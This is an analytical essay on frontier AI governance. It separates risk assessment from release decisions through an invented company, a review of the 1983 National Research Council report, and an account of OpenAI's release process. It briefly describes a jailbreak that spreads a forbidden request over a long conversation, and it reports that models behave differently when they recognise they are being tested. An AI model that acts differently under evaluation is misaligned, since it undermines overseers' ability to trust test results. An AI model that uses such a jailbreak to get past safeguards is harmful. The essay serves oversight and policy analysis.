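# Separating Risk Assessment from Risk-Benefit Decisions in Frontier AI Governance

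## Two jobs in a release decision: estimating the risk and deciding whether to take it

Before a company releases a new AI model, it has to estimate how dangerous the model is and decide whether to release it. *Risk assessment* means estimating what harm could occur, how likely it is and how uncertain the estimate is. *Risk management* means choosing what to do about a risk, given costs, benefits and feasibility. It includes the *risk-benefit decision*, which means deciding whether to train, use or release a model by weighing its expected benefits against its risk. The vocabulary comes from government, where the US National Research Council distinguished assessment from management in a 1983 report on federal regulation. Companies that build the most capable models now usually give assessment to one group and the risk-benefit decision to another.

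Those models are called *frontier AI*, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones.

### An invented release

Suppose a company called Tallis has finished training a model, Tallis 4, and wants to start selling access to it in four weeks. Most of what happens in this example resembles real practice.

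Tallis has a *safety framework*, meaning a developer's published rules for assessing and handling severe risks from its models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such frameworks as built mostly from if-then commitments, which require the developer to take certain measures if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The level of ability that triggers the stronger measures is a *capability threshold*. Tallis's threshold for biological weapons is that a model can "meaningfully help" a person with a basic scientific education to make one. The UK government advises writing thresholds so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them, but two people at Tallis could easily disagree about "meaningfully".

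The nine members of the safety team are the *assessors*, the people who produce or review the risk assessment. They begin with *dangerous-capability evaluations*, tests of whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm through misuse or accident, such as writing code that exploits software flaws or troubleshooting the production of a biological weapon. They test a version of Tallis 4 that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, since a determined user may find a way around the refusals. In one trial, volunteers with the model get 44% of the steps in a planning exercise right, and volunteers with only a search engine get 29%. Nobody on the team is sure how much real-world risk that 15-point difference implies. The trial may overstate the risk because planning on paper is very different from laboratory work, or understate it because the volunteers had only two days. The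 team writes that it cannot rule out that Tallis 4 has crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that several real developers reached the same conclusion about new models in 2025 and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

*Safeguards* are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. Tallis trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that screens requests and replies, and limits the advanced biology features to customers it has vetted. All three are among the examples in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice on the most advanced models.

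The assessors must next estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A red team, whose members attack the system the way an adversary would, spends a week on it and finds one way through, which is to spread a forbidden request over a very long conversation. The engineers fix this, and the red team spends two days attacking the fix without breaking it. No formula converts a fixed bypass and two days of further testing into a number for the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun exploring structured ways to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of residual risk. The Tallis team settles on "moderate, low confidence". Its confidence is low because two days without a successful attack are weak evidence, and Bengio and colleagues warn more generally that flaws often escape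 red teams with limited time or access.

The team's forty-page report goes to an *advisory group*, which reviews assessments and makes recommendations but has no power to decide. Its six members come from security, law, policy and research. They recommend release, with a weekly review of how people use the model, and send the chief executive a two-page memo. The memo gives the rating as "moderate" and describes the risk as manageable, but the words "low confidence" appear only in an annex.

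The chief executive also has reasons to launch the model. A hospital group is waiting for it, and researchers want to use it to find drug candidates. A competitor will probably launch within days, and her finance staff estimate that a month's delay would cost $40 million. She weighs all this against a moderate, manageable risk and approves the launch. Two days after the launch, a board committee receives a one-page notice that Tallis has released the model in line with its safety framework.

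Four months later, a user gets past the filter with a variant of the long-conversation trick and publishes the method. A reporter asks who at Tallis had accepted that risk and gets four accurate answers. The assessors had reported their low confidence but made no decision. The advisory group had only made a recommendation. The chief executive had followed her experts' advice, and the committee had learned of the launch afterward.

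### Two claims about dividing the work

The claim in favour of the arrangement at Tallis is that assessors report risk more truthfully when they do not weigh benefits. The claim against it is that dividing the work lets each party say that someone else made the decision.

The argument for the claim about truthfulness starts with the discretion involved in choosing the word "moderate". The same evidence would also have supported "high", and a more relaxed team might have written "low". If the person choosing the word is also responsible for the $40 million, the money can influence the choice, possibly without anyone noticing. This matters more when measurements are poor, as they are for frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues report that test scores do not reliably predict how models behave in use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and act differently.

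There are two complications. First, a truthful assessor should neither overstate nor understate a risk, but one who loses nothing from a delay may exaggerate it to avoid blame later. Second, an assessor who does not weigh benefits may still know what the employer wants, as on the Tallis team, where everyone knew the launch date.

The claim about ownership concerns a role that Tallis never filled, the *decision owner*, who is the named person who accepts the remaining risk and answers for having done so. The chief executive comes closest, but she approved only the launch. Nobody signed a statement accepting a moderate risk that the company had measured badly. The UK government's list of good practices includes named individual accountability for key decisions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) includes a "risk owner", a person responsible for managing a particular risk, alongside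 board-level oversight and an independent audit function. A risk owner is not quite a decision owner, because someone can manage a risk from day to day that somebody else chose to run.

The two claims are compatible. At Tallis, dividing the work may have kept the launch date from affecting the rating, and it certainly helped keep the person who relied on the rating from learning how weak it was. Anyone designing such an arrangement therefore needs to know which of its features keep the rating truthful and which leave no one responsible.

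### Four things that "separation" can mean

Tallis could say publicly that it separates risk assessment from its release decisions. That statement could describe at least four arrangements, and a company can have any of them without the others.

*Conceptual separation* keeps the two kinds of judgment distinct in the written record, whoever makes them. One person could do this in a memo that puts the estimate in one part and the decision in another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes risk analysis (how likely and how severe the harm is), risk evaluation (comparing the result with criteria the organisation set beforehand) and the deployment decision. The European Commission's chapter follows a similar order. A developer estimates the probability and severity of harm, determines whether the risk is acceptable, then decides whether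 to proceed. The developer's report to the regulator must describe how it made that decision.

Mixing the two judgments makes a risk rating harder to interpret and can lead to benefits being counted twice. The UK government's document lists a model's potential benefits among the things a risk assessment should take into account. If the Tallis assessors had followed that advice, a reader could not have known whether "moderate" meant that the danger was moderate, or that it was serious and the drug research had lowered the rating. The chief executive would then have counted the drug research a second time when she weighed the benefits.

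Capability thresholds make it harder to separate estimating a risk from deciding whether to take it. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier companies currently rely on these thresholds to determine whether a risk is acceptable. Whoever set the threshold had already judged how much capability is too much, so an assessor who reports that a model falls below it is also, in effect, declaring the risk acceptable.

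**Separating people** means having different people make the two judgments, as Tallis does. Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, usually work this way too. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer typically prepares the case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and decision-makers such as the board or a regulator receive it. Separate people can still produce documents that mix the two judgments, as the advisory group did when it put "moderate", an estimate, next to "manageable", which is closer to a verdict.

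**Separating reporting lines** concerns who hires, pays and promotes the assessors. If the Tallis safety team answers to the head of product, its members don't make the release decision, but their careers still depend on someone who wants the launch. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company can satisfy the rule on responsibilities by, among other things, putting risk assessments under an executive who does not also run research or product development. The same provision gives ownership of the risk to executives who do run those activities, apparently because whoever creates a risk should have to manage it. *Organisational separation* means giving the two kinds of judgment to different units or bodies, and it usually involves separating both people and reporting lines.

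Assessors can also come from outside the company. Chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting independent evaluators who get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, an arrangement that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls an embedded assessment. These evaluators are further from the company's hierarchy than internal assessors and see more than an outside tester would.

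**Separating the power to stop.** Under this arrangement, someone other than the main decision-maker can halt the release. One form is *concurrence*, in which the decision cannot go ahead unless a second party agrees. Tallis gives no one else this power. The chief executive can launch over the advisory group's objections, and the board committee is told too late to do anything except ask for a withdrawal. An assessor can have excellent access and a protected salary and still have no way to prevent a launch. What an embedded evaluator does after finding something alarming is also a design choice, and Charnock and colleagues include escalation among the seven design questions they examine.

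Giving the assessors a veto would weaken the argument for trusting their estimates, which relied on their not weighing benefits. Once they can stop a launch, they are taking part in the risk-benefit decision, and colleagues will bring up the $40 million and the hospital group with them. The assessors might resist this pressure, but they would still have to weigh benefits. A rule can stop some launches instead of a person. Under the European Commission's chapter, a company proceeds only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, though it makes that determination itself.

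### Why a company is not a regulator

The Tallis chief executive is deciding whether to release a product that earns money for her own company, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who never bought it. An agency deciding whether to allow a pesticide has no such income from sales. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an ordinary market failure, in which developers may have too little reason to invest in reducing harms from AI because many of those potential harms affect third parties. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Legal liability could make developers pay for some of the harm, but it is uncertain how well existing law does this for AI, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

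Some of the benefits fall on outsiders too. If Tallis 4 speeds up the search for a drug, patients gain far more than Tallis earns in fees. The company's own accounts are therefore a poor guide to both the harms and the benefits of a release. A chief executive who looked only at revenue could be too cautious about a model with large public benefits and small private ones, although at Tallis the $40 million pushed toward less caution.

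It also mattered that only the $40 million came to her as a number. The risk was described with an adjective, and the benefit to patients with an anecdote. In its published conclusions from an expert meeting on risk tiers, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) says that decision-makers should consider benefits alongside risks, but that benefits remain too hard to estimate for good comparisons. In practice, a decision-maker in that position compares whatever has figures attached.

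In some industries, regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. By contrast, Tallis wrote its own threshold, ran its own tests against it and judged the result. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

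AIGI points out that, in current practice, each company also decides only about its own model, although the public bears the risk from all of them. Ten companies might each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster and consider it small. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

Regulators have interests of their own. Officials may get more blame for an accident than credit for a useful product, and elected governments put pressure on them. Regulators also know less than developers, who hold the test results, the training data and the record of what went wrong during development. Moving the decision out of the company would remove the profit motive, but also some of that knowledge. But when a regulator keeps its scientists out of weighing the benefits, officials with a public mandate do it, whereas in a company the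 job falls to the executives who gain most from a launch.

When a system is released publicly, outsiders at least know that somebody made a decision. Developers often use their newest systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that far less is known about how they decide to do that. Some researchers suggest that internal rules for it may be largely absent. Engineers at Tallis had been using Tallis 4 for six weeks before the safety team finished its tests, and the company has no record of anyone deciding that they should.

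## What the 1983 report recommended and what it rejected

Around 1980 the US Congress asked for a study of whether the scientists who estimate a chemical's danger should work outside the agency that decides whether to restrict it. The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, gave the work to a committee of fourteen people from universities, companies, a trade union and the National Cancer Institute. The resulting report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), recommended that agencies keep the assessment of a risk distinct from the decision about what to do, but advised against moving the assessment to an outside organisation.

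### Why Congress asked

Congress passed many new laws on toxic substances in the 1970s, while laboratories became able to detect those substances at ever lower concentrations. Until then, regulators had mostly looked for a dose with no observed effect in animals and allowed people some fraction of it. This did not work for cancer, because nobody could demonstrate a harmless dose above zero. Evidence was also scarce, since researchers had tested only about 7,000 of the more than five million known substances. The National Research Council counted fewer than 30 agents with a definite link to cancer in humans and about 1,500 that reportedly caused it in animals.

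Agencies were therefore imposing large costs on the basis of evidence that the affected companies could easily dispute. Frank Press, who chaired the National Research Council, wrote in his covering letter that decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation and asbestos had all recently come into question. Congress had passed a special law to keep the sweetener saccharin on the market. In 1979, before its own scientists could evaluate the critical data, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced that it was considering action against nitrite. The evidence that asbestos harms people was clear, however, so the parties to that dispute were presumably arguing mostly about what to do.

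Critics accused regulators of shading their estimates to support what they already wanted to do. They argued that an agency that expects to defend a rule in court will overstate the risks it has decided to regulate and understate the ones it has decided to leave alone. The word "moderate" at Tallis raises the same worry, except that these critics feared exaggeration at least as much as complacency. Others complained that agencies could not attract good scientists, or that several agencies duplicated work on the same substance and reached inconsistent results.

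Two proposals would have taken disputed scientific questions away from the agencies. H.R. 638, a bill from Representative William Wampler, would have created a National Science Council to settle them. The American Industrial Health Council (AIHC), an industry group whose representatives to the committee came from companies such as Monsanto and Procter & Gamble, wanted a central science panel under the National Academy of Sciences. A 1981 law had applied a milder version of the idea to one agency, requiring the Consumer Product Safety Commission to consult seven outside scientists before making a rule about a product it believed might cause cancer, birth defects or gene mutations. The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the committee's chapter on the agencies, describes all three.

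| | H.R. 638 | AIHC proposal | Consumer-product panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 15, full-time | 15, part-time | 7, with a new panel for each case |
| Scope | Formal adjudications at several agencies | Any agency proceeding with a risk assessment at issue | Rules of one agency |
| Deadline | 90 days | None | 120 days, unless the agency allows more |
| Force of the findings | Binding on the agency | Presumed valid, but open to rebuttal | Agency must consider them, but apparently need not follow them |

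The difference in the last row affects who is responsible for the decision. Under H.R. 638, an agency would have had to defend a regulation that rested on findings it could not change. The consumer-product law left the commission in charge but required it to include the panel's evaluation in its proposed and final rules. This made the scientists harder to ignore, because any disagreement with them would have been public. The commission picked the seven panel members from 21 people nominated by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. Government employees and people with financial ties to makers or sellers of consumer products could not serve.

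The FDA had already tried handing a dispute to scientists, and it had gone badly. The agency had created "boards of inquiry", panels of three independent scientists who could hear a dispute in place of a judge. It had used a board only once, for the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length about who should sit on it, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame, but the head of the FDA rejected that conclusion, questioned the board's science and corrected its reading of the law.

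### The four steps, using formaldehyde

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. Formaldehyde is a good example, because in 1980 a panel of 16 government scientists carried out the first two steps for it, and four agencies then had to decide what to do with the result.

*Hazard identification* means determining whether a substance can cause the harm. The panel reviewed an animal study by the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology and concluded that formaldehyde causes cancer in animals that inhale it. It also found that no available study of human populations negated the inference that people were at risk too. This first step therefore already went beyond the data by extending results from animals to people. Toxicologists routinely do this, and the committee thought animal tests had generally proved reliable, but it also expected some results to have little relevance to humans.

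*Dose-response assessment* means working out how the chance of harm changes with the dose. The panel also did this for formaldehyde. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* explains that this is generally difficult because laboratories use much higher doses than people usually encounter. They typically give one group of animals the most it can tolerate, a second group half as much and a third group none. Even the largest study on record, with 24,000 animals, aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour rates by 1%, while regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

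The way this gap is filled can change the estimated risk a hundredfold, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory tests a substance on groups of 50 animals. Tumours develop in five animals in the high-dose group (10%), two in the half-dose group and none in the group that got nothing. If risk is proportional to dose, the half-dose group should have 2.5 animals with tumours on average. If risk is proportional to the square of the dose, it should have 1.25. The observed two fits either rule. For a person who receives one-hundredth of the high dose, the first rule gives a risk of 10% × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000, and the second gives 10% × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. If the substance has no effect below some threshold and this dose is under it, the risk is zero.

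The committee gave a real example of this, in which five curves fitted the same mouse data but diverged at low doses. Most experts would have discarded one of the five because it was hard to imagine a biological mechanism that would produce it. But no practical experiment could show which of the other four was right, so an assessor who needs a number has to decide how cautious to be.

*Exposure assessment* means estimating which people the substance reaches, how much of it reaches them, how often and for how long. For example, a family in a house with formaldehyde foam in the walls breathes in a different amount from a worker in a factory that uses the chemical. *Risk characterisation* combines the exposure and dose-response estimates to give the expected amount of disease, along with the uncertainty from all the earlier steps. The formaldehyde panel did not estimate the risk for any exposed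 group and left that to the agencies.

The agencies then responded differently. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the foam insulation in early 1982, relying partly on the panel and partly on its own assessments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declined to act because it found that the animal data gave no reasonable basis for concluding there was a significant risk of serious or widespread cancer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace standards, refused to issue an emergency standard. The FDA did nothing because it judged that the products it regulates cause very little exposure.

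According to the National Academies, the panel had still done its job. People are exposed to different amounts of formaldehyde in the places each agency oversees, and the agencies work under different laws, so the same assessment can reasonably lead one agency to ban it and another to take no action. This is a good reason to keep the risk assessment distinct from the regulatory decision, since a reader who could not tell them apart would think one agency had got its science wrong.

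The panel reported shortly before the 1980 election, which signalled a fundamental change of policy at the EPA and OSHA. That change may also explain how the agencies responded to the panel, although both gave reasons based on the evidence. The committee could not determine how far the EPA had relied on the panel, because the agency's position was equivocal and poorly documented. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the EPA thought formaldehyde was less dangerous than the panel did, or simply did not want to regulate it.

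### Why the committee would not move the assessors out

The committee's first recommendation was that agencies keep the findings and judgments in a risk assessment conceptually separate from the political, economic and technical considerations that go into choosing a response. It rejected proposals in H.R. 638 and from the AIHC to move assessment to an organisation separate from the regulatory agencies.

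The 1983 report accepted some kinds of organisational separation. An agency could still put its risk assessors in a different office from the people who write regulations, depending on the advantages and disadvantages for that agency. The report therefore provides no argument against an AI company giving risk assessment to its own safety team, and not much of one in favour.

The committee accepted that separating the staffs might help keep considerations such as cost out of the risk estimates. It also thought that people could stop believing an assessment if such considerations even appeared to have influenced it. But it thought the main problem was missing knowledge, which separating the staffs would not supply. For example, it would not show what formaldehyde does at low doses. Better assessments would also not have satisfied the many critics whose real objection was to the regulations,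 because assessment is only one of the things that go into a regulation.

The committee's most important argument, I would say, for anyone dividing these jobs today, was that assessment itself contains policy choices.

In 1980, for example, a subcommittee of outside scientists reviewed an EPA unit's assessments of six industrial chemicals. It objected to how the unit had treated mouse liver tumours as evidence of cancer risk and to its use of a single model for low doses. The reviewers regarded these as scientific questions, but the EPA's staff thought that science could not settle them and that the agency had settled them by adopting a policy of caution. Both sides were scientists, so sending the scientists to a separate organisation would only have moved the disagreement there.

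The committee called choices like these *risk assessment policy*. They differ from ordinary risk management because they apply to every similar assessment and do not depend on the cost of restricting a particular chemical. The National Research Council argued that an outside body making the assessments would also make these policy choices, and would have to become politically accountable for them. Opponents of H.R. 638 similarly argued that the regulatory agency could not properly answer for a decision unless it was responsible for every part of it, including the assessment.

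That argument implies that keeping the assessors inside the organisation solves the accountability problem only if the organisation is itself accountable. A federal agency answers to Congress and the courts, and either can overrule it. Choosing the word "moderate" at Tallis was also a policy choice, but nobody there had to defend it to anyone outside the company.

Separation also makes it harder for assessors and decision-makers to talk to each other. Assessors need to know which responses are under consideration, because each would lead to a different level of exposure and so a different risk. The committee explained in the National Academies' *Recommendations* that decision-makers need to hear from assessors how good the evidence is and how much the result depends on the assumptions. The Tallis chief executive never had this discussion with the assessors.

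### What happened at the agencies

The committee's remaining reasons, delay and the lack of any clearly superior structure, came from looking at how real agencies had arranged the work.

Workplace safety was the clearest case of full separation. A 1970 law gave research to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) and standard-setting to OSHA, and put the two in different government departments. Congress meant them to work closely together, but until 1976 NIOSH chose which substances to study based on how serious it thought they were, and OSHA had little or no say. NIOSH sent OSHA documents on dozens of substances, and relatively few led to standards. In ten years OSHA issued permanent standards for 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single proceeding.

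OSHA eventually hired its own health scientists and began making its own assessments, so the government was paying for the work twice. NIOSH also went beyond assessment in its documents, covering engineering questions and recommending specific standards. The separation was meant to keep economic considerations out of NIOSH's estimates, but the National Academies found it hard to determine whether it had.

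OSHA also tried separation on a smaller scale. For carcinogens, one office was supposed to assess the risk and another to draft the standard, but OSHA had too few people, so the same staff did both. A small AI company could easily have the same problem.

The EPA put its Carcinogen Assessment Group in its research office, away from the offices that write regulations. The group had eleven full-time professionals in 1982, had lost only one person since 1976 and had assessed about 150 chemicals. The committee found that this arrangement protected the staff from day-to-day pressure. But one of the EPA's main programmes, the Office of Toxic Substances, did not use it, apparently in part because the group took too long.

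The group also kept changing its rules for interpreting evidence without publishing them all in one document. Its assessments usually did not explain which rules it had followed or why, so outside reviewers often could not tell scientific judgments from policy judgments. This is probably the most useful case in the report for a company with a separate safety team, because the EPA had successfully separated its risk assessors from its decision-makers and its written assessments still mixed the two kinds of judgment.

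The FDA's food bureau did nearly the reverse. Its scientists and regulators worked in the same bureau, and the memorandum recommending approval of a food additive contained both scientific and regulatory judgments. The bureau still left benefits out of the decision, because the law on additives dealt only with safety. For contaminants, which nobody adds on purpose, the law let the bureau weigh the risk against food losses and higher prices, and it did. A rule about which factors may count can therefore provide some of the separation that people expect from organisational structure, but not all of it, as the bureau's handling of nitrite shows.

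After reviewing these cases, the committee found no clear evidence that any one structure produced better or more honest assessments. But the committee could have missed a modest benefit from separation. There were no accepted criteria for judging an assessment's quality and little data, so the members relied heavily on their own experience. They looked mostly at the 1970s and left out other countries, whose institutions were too different. The cases also came from government, so they cannot show how much separation helps when the assessors' employer profits from a low estimate of risk.

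### What the committee proposed instead

The first remedy was a written assessment, finished before the agency decides whether to regulate. It should describe the evidence and its gaps, and explain each assumption the assessors made to fill a gap. The committee also wanted an assessment for important decisions not to regulate, since doing nothing can harm people. When assessors have to explain every step, they and others are more likely to notice if the cost of a regulation has influenced the estimate.

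A rule about the assessment alone would not have helped at Tallis, because it does not cover the summary that the decision-maker actually reads.

The second remedy was review by independent scientists. The National Academies recommended that reviewers not work for the agency whose assessment they were reviewing, and that they stay out of cases in which they or their employers had a substantial interest. Their written evaluations would be public. Agencies listen less once they have announced what they intend to do, so the review should come before the announcement. In an emergency, the agency could act at once and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.

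The review would not bind the agency. The committee wanted the agency to keep authority over its own actions, but to discuss any important criticism when it proposed a regulation. It expected serious criticism to make an agency reconsider even without binding force. It also expected assessors to be more careful if they knew that eminent scientists would read their work.

The EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel on pesticides was the main evidence that outside review of an agency's risk assessments could work. The EPA's head chose its seven members from twelve outside nominees, and it met in public, generally once a month. The panel agreed with most of the agency's assessments, and its support made them harder to challenge. It refused to support the EPA's plan to hold hearings on the herbicide 2,4,5-T because it wanted more data first, but the EPA went ahead anyway. The panel often commented on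 both the size of the risk and what the EPA should do about it, partly because Congress had asked it to review proposed actions along with the science.

The subcommittee that argued about mouse liver tumours was less useful. It did not write a report, which left people confused about its objections. The committee concluded that standing panels work better than temporary ones, which spend much of their time finding out what their members think and what the panel's job is.

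An advisory panel can have more power than its name suggests. Starting in 1972, the FDA had 17 panels review the ingredients of nonprescription medicines. They met 522 times over nine years, and some of their reports ran to more than 1,000 pages. The FDA reserved the right to disagree with the panels but seldom did, and it sometimes backed down after disagreeing. The committee observed that such panels share some of the agency's authority over conclusions about risk, although legally they only advise. An agency official still signs the regulation but may have exercised little judgment.

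The third remedy was *inference guidelines*, which are rules, set in advance, for what to assume where the evidence leaves a gap. For example, a guideline might specify which curve to use when estimating the effect of low doses from data on high doses. Setting the rule in advance saves an agency from arguing about the same general question for every chemical, and means the agency chooses its assumption before it knows which company the answer will hurt. The National Research Council wanted all federal agencies to use the same guidelines but to be able to depart from them when the scientific evidence was unusual.

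At Tallis, the assessors might have had a guideline to assume that a two-day trial understates the danger unless they had evidence otherwise. The rating would then have depended less on who was on the team.

An assessment that follows a guideline still contains policy choices. OSHA's 1980 cancer guidelines reflected the policy views of the senior officials then in office, and by the time the committee reported, their successors were considering changes that reflected their own. Putting the choices in a guideline lets people find and dispute them. Someone also needs to be responsible for the guideline, because whoever writes it has made part of every later decision.

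The last remedy was a permanent Board on Risk Assessment Methods. It would draft and revise the guidelines, explain each option's assumptions and policy consequences, study how agencies used the guidelines and identify research needs. The committee proposed setting it up under the National Academy of Sciences, where the AIHC had also wanted its science panel. The board would have worked on general methods, while the AIHC's panel would have evaluated particular chemicals. Press wrote in his letter that the idea was the committee's alone and that the Academy would consider any such request afresh.

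In *Risk in the 1980's*, Coodley (1984), counsel to a Senate subcommittee, reached a similar conclusion about the bills then before Congress. She argued that centralising scientific fact-finding would not make decisions more consistent or predictable, and she preferred coordination between agencies and scientific advisory panels. Her article drew on the 1983 report, including its definitions, so it is not entirely independent support.

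Belzer complained in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* that, despite the remedies, federal assessments still mixed policy with science by using cautious models and assumptions. He thought this made it hard to tell serious hazards from trivial ones and led to too much spending on very small risks. His was an opinion piece from one side of a long argument, but it raises a fair concern about guidelines. If every assumption in an assessment is cautious, the final number can be far too high even when the assessors follow every rule, and a decision-maker who sees only that number will not know how much of it is due to caution.

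## How AI companies divide the two jobs

At OpenAI, staff test a model, an internal advisory group reviews the results and recommends what to do, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release it. A board committee can stop the release. The arrangement at Tallis was similar, except that its committee could not stop a release. OpenAI's rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which was apparently still in force in November 2026.

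### How a model goes through OpenAI's process

The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The High threshold for biology resembles the one at Tallis. A model reaches this threshold if it gives someone with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

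Staff begin with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go into a *Capabilities Report* for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert red teams. OpenAI describes the conclusion as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, so the test scores alone do not determine it.

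When a model is over a threshold, a second document, the *Safeguards Report*, describes the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work, the residual risk and any notable limitations of the information. The advisory group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

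The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee. Leadership makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the residual risk. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

Under these rules, the reporter who asked who at Tallis had accepted the risk would have had an answer, either the chief executive or the person she designated. The chief executive might still have missed the words "low confidence", because the assessors would have put them in the Safeguards Report, which goes to the advisory group. The group must give leadership its recommendation, its reasons and "any applicable risks", but the rules do not require it to pass on the report. An assessor at OpenAI can find out what the group made of the evidence, because employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

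In the framework, OpenAI also promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. This commitment is weaker than it looks, because leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendations. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagrees, the chief executive's view prevails unless the board intervenes. OpenAI could then release the model and say that it had kept its promise.

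### What changed after 2023

In the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a beta, an advisory group already made recommendations and the chief executive made the decisions. Later changes mostly concerned the information the board receives and the powers it has. The largest came in October 2025, when OpenAI made commitments to two state attorneys general so that it could restructure. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main commitments.

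| | Beta, December 2023 | Framework, April 2025 | Commitments, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The Preparedness team "conducts research, evaluations, monitoring" | Staff whom the decision rules do not name | Not addressed |
| Who recommends | The advisory group; leadership appoints it "in consultation with" the board | The advisory group; leadership appoints it | Not addressed |
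| Who decides | Leadership, as "default decision-maker" | Leadership "can approve or reject" recommendations | The board committee can "require mitigation measures" |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board "may reverse a decision" | The board "may reverse a decision"; its committee "can review decisions" | The committee can halt a release, even of a model below the thresholds |
| Where benefits enter | No stated test | No stated test | Directors may "consider only the mission" on safety and security |

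The 2025 version guarantees the board less information, at least on paper. In the beta, the Preparedness team sent a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board, and the board was to receive appropriate documents without having to ask. The 2025 decision rules include no monthly report, but give the board's committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports. The committee therefore needs some idea of what might be wrong before it can know to ask for a report.

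OpenAI also made its promise of outside checks more conditional. In 2023, it said that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations. In the 2025 version, outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible".

OpenAI's change to how it evaluates safeguards is harder to judge. The beta allowed the company to release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, which OpenAI determined by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. OpenAI later called that approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard separately instead. This is probably better science, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer a cleverer user. But the new standard, "sufficiently minimize", leaves more to the advisory group's judgment than a score does, and by then leadership could appoint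 the group without consulting the board.

Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. It is unclear how many members work on products. The framework describes them as "OpenAI leaders", while *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the same version, describes them as "internal safety leaders".

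### Who has the final say on a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controls the business. A restructuring turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for more than a year and, after securing commitments, did not object to it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with the company on October 27, 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025).

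The board's Safety and Security Committee predates the restructuring. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. The April 2025 framework gave the board as a whole the power to reverse a decision.

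Since October 2025 the committee has apparently been able to act alone. It belongs to the nonprofit and can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Those thresholds cover only the dangers the company anticipated, so a committee that could only enforce them would be unable to act on a new one. Kolter is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

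Accounts differ on whether this gives the committee the final say. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, describes the nonprofit as having "approval rights" over safety and security decisions, which would amount to concurrence. The Delaware Department of Justice describes a weaker power to step in. The difference matters when the committee does nothing, perhaps because it heard too late or did not understand what it heard. The launch would then wait if the committee had approval rights, but go ahead if it only had a power to halt.

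OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, fits the weaker reading. For release decisions, it refers to the April 2025 rules, under which leadership makes them. The framework describes the committee as part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit's present name, so it must have been written after the restructuring or in anticipation of it.

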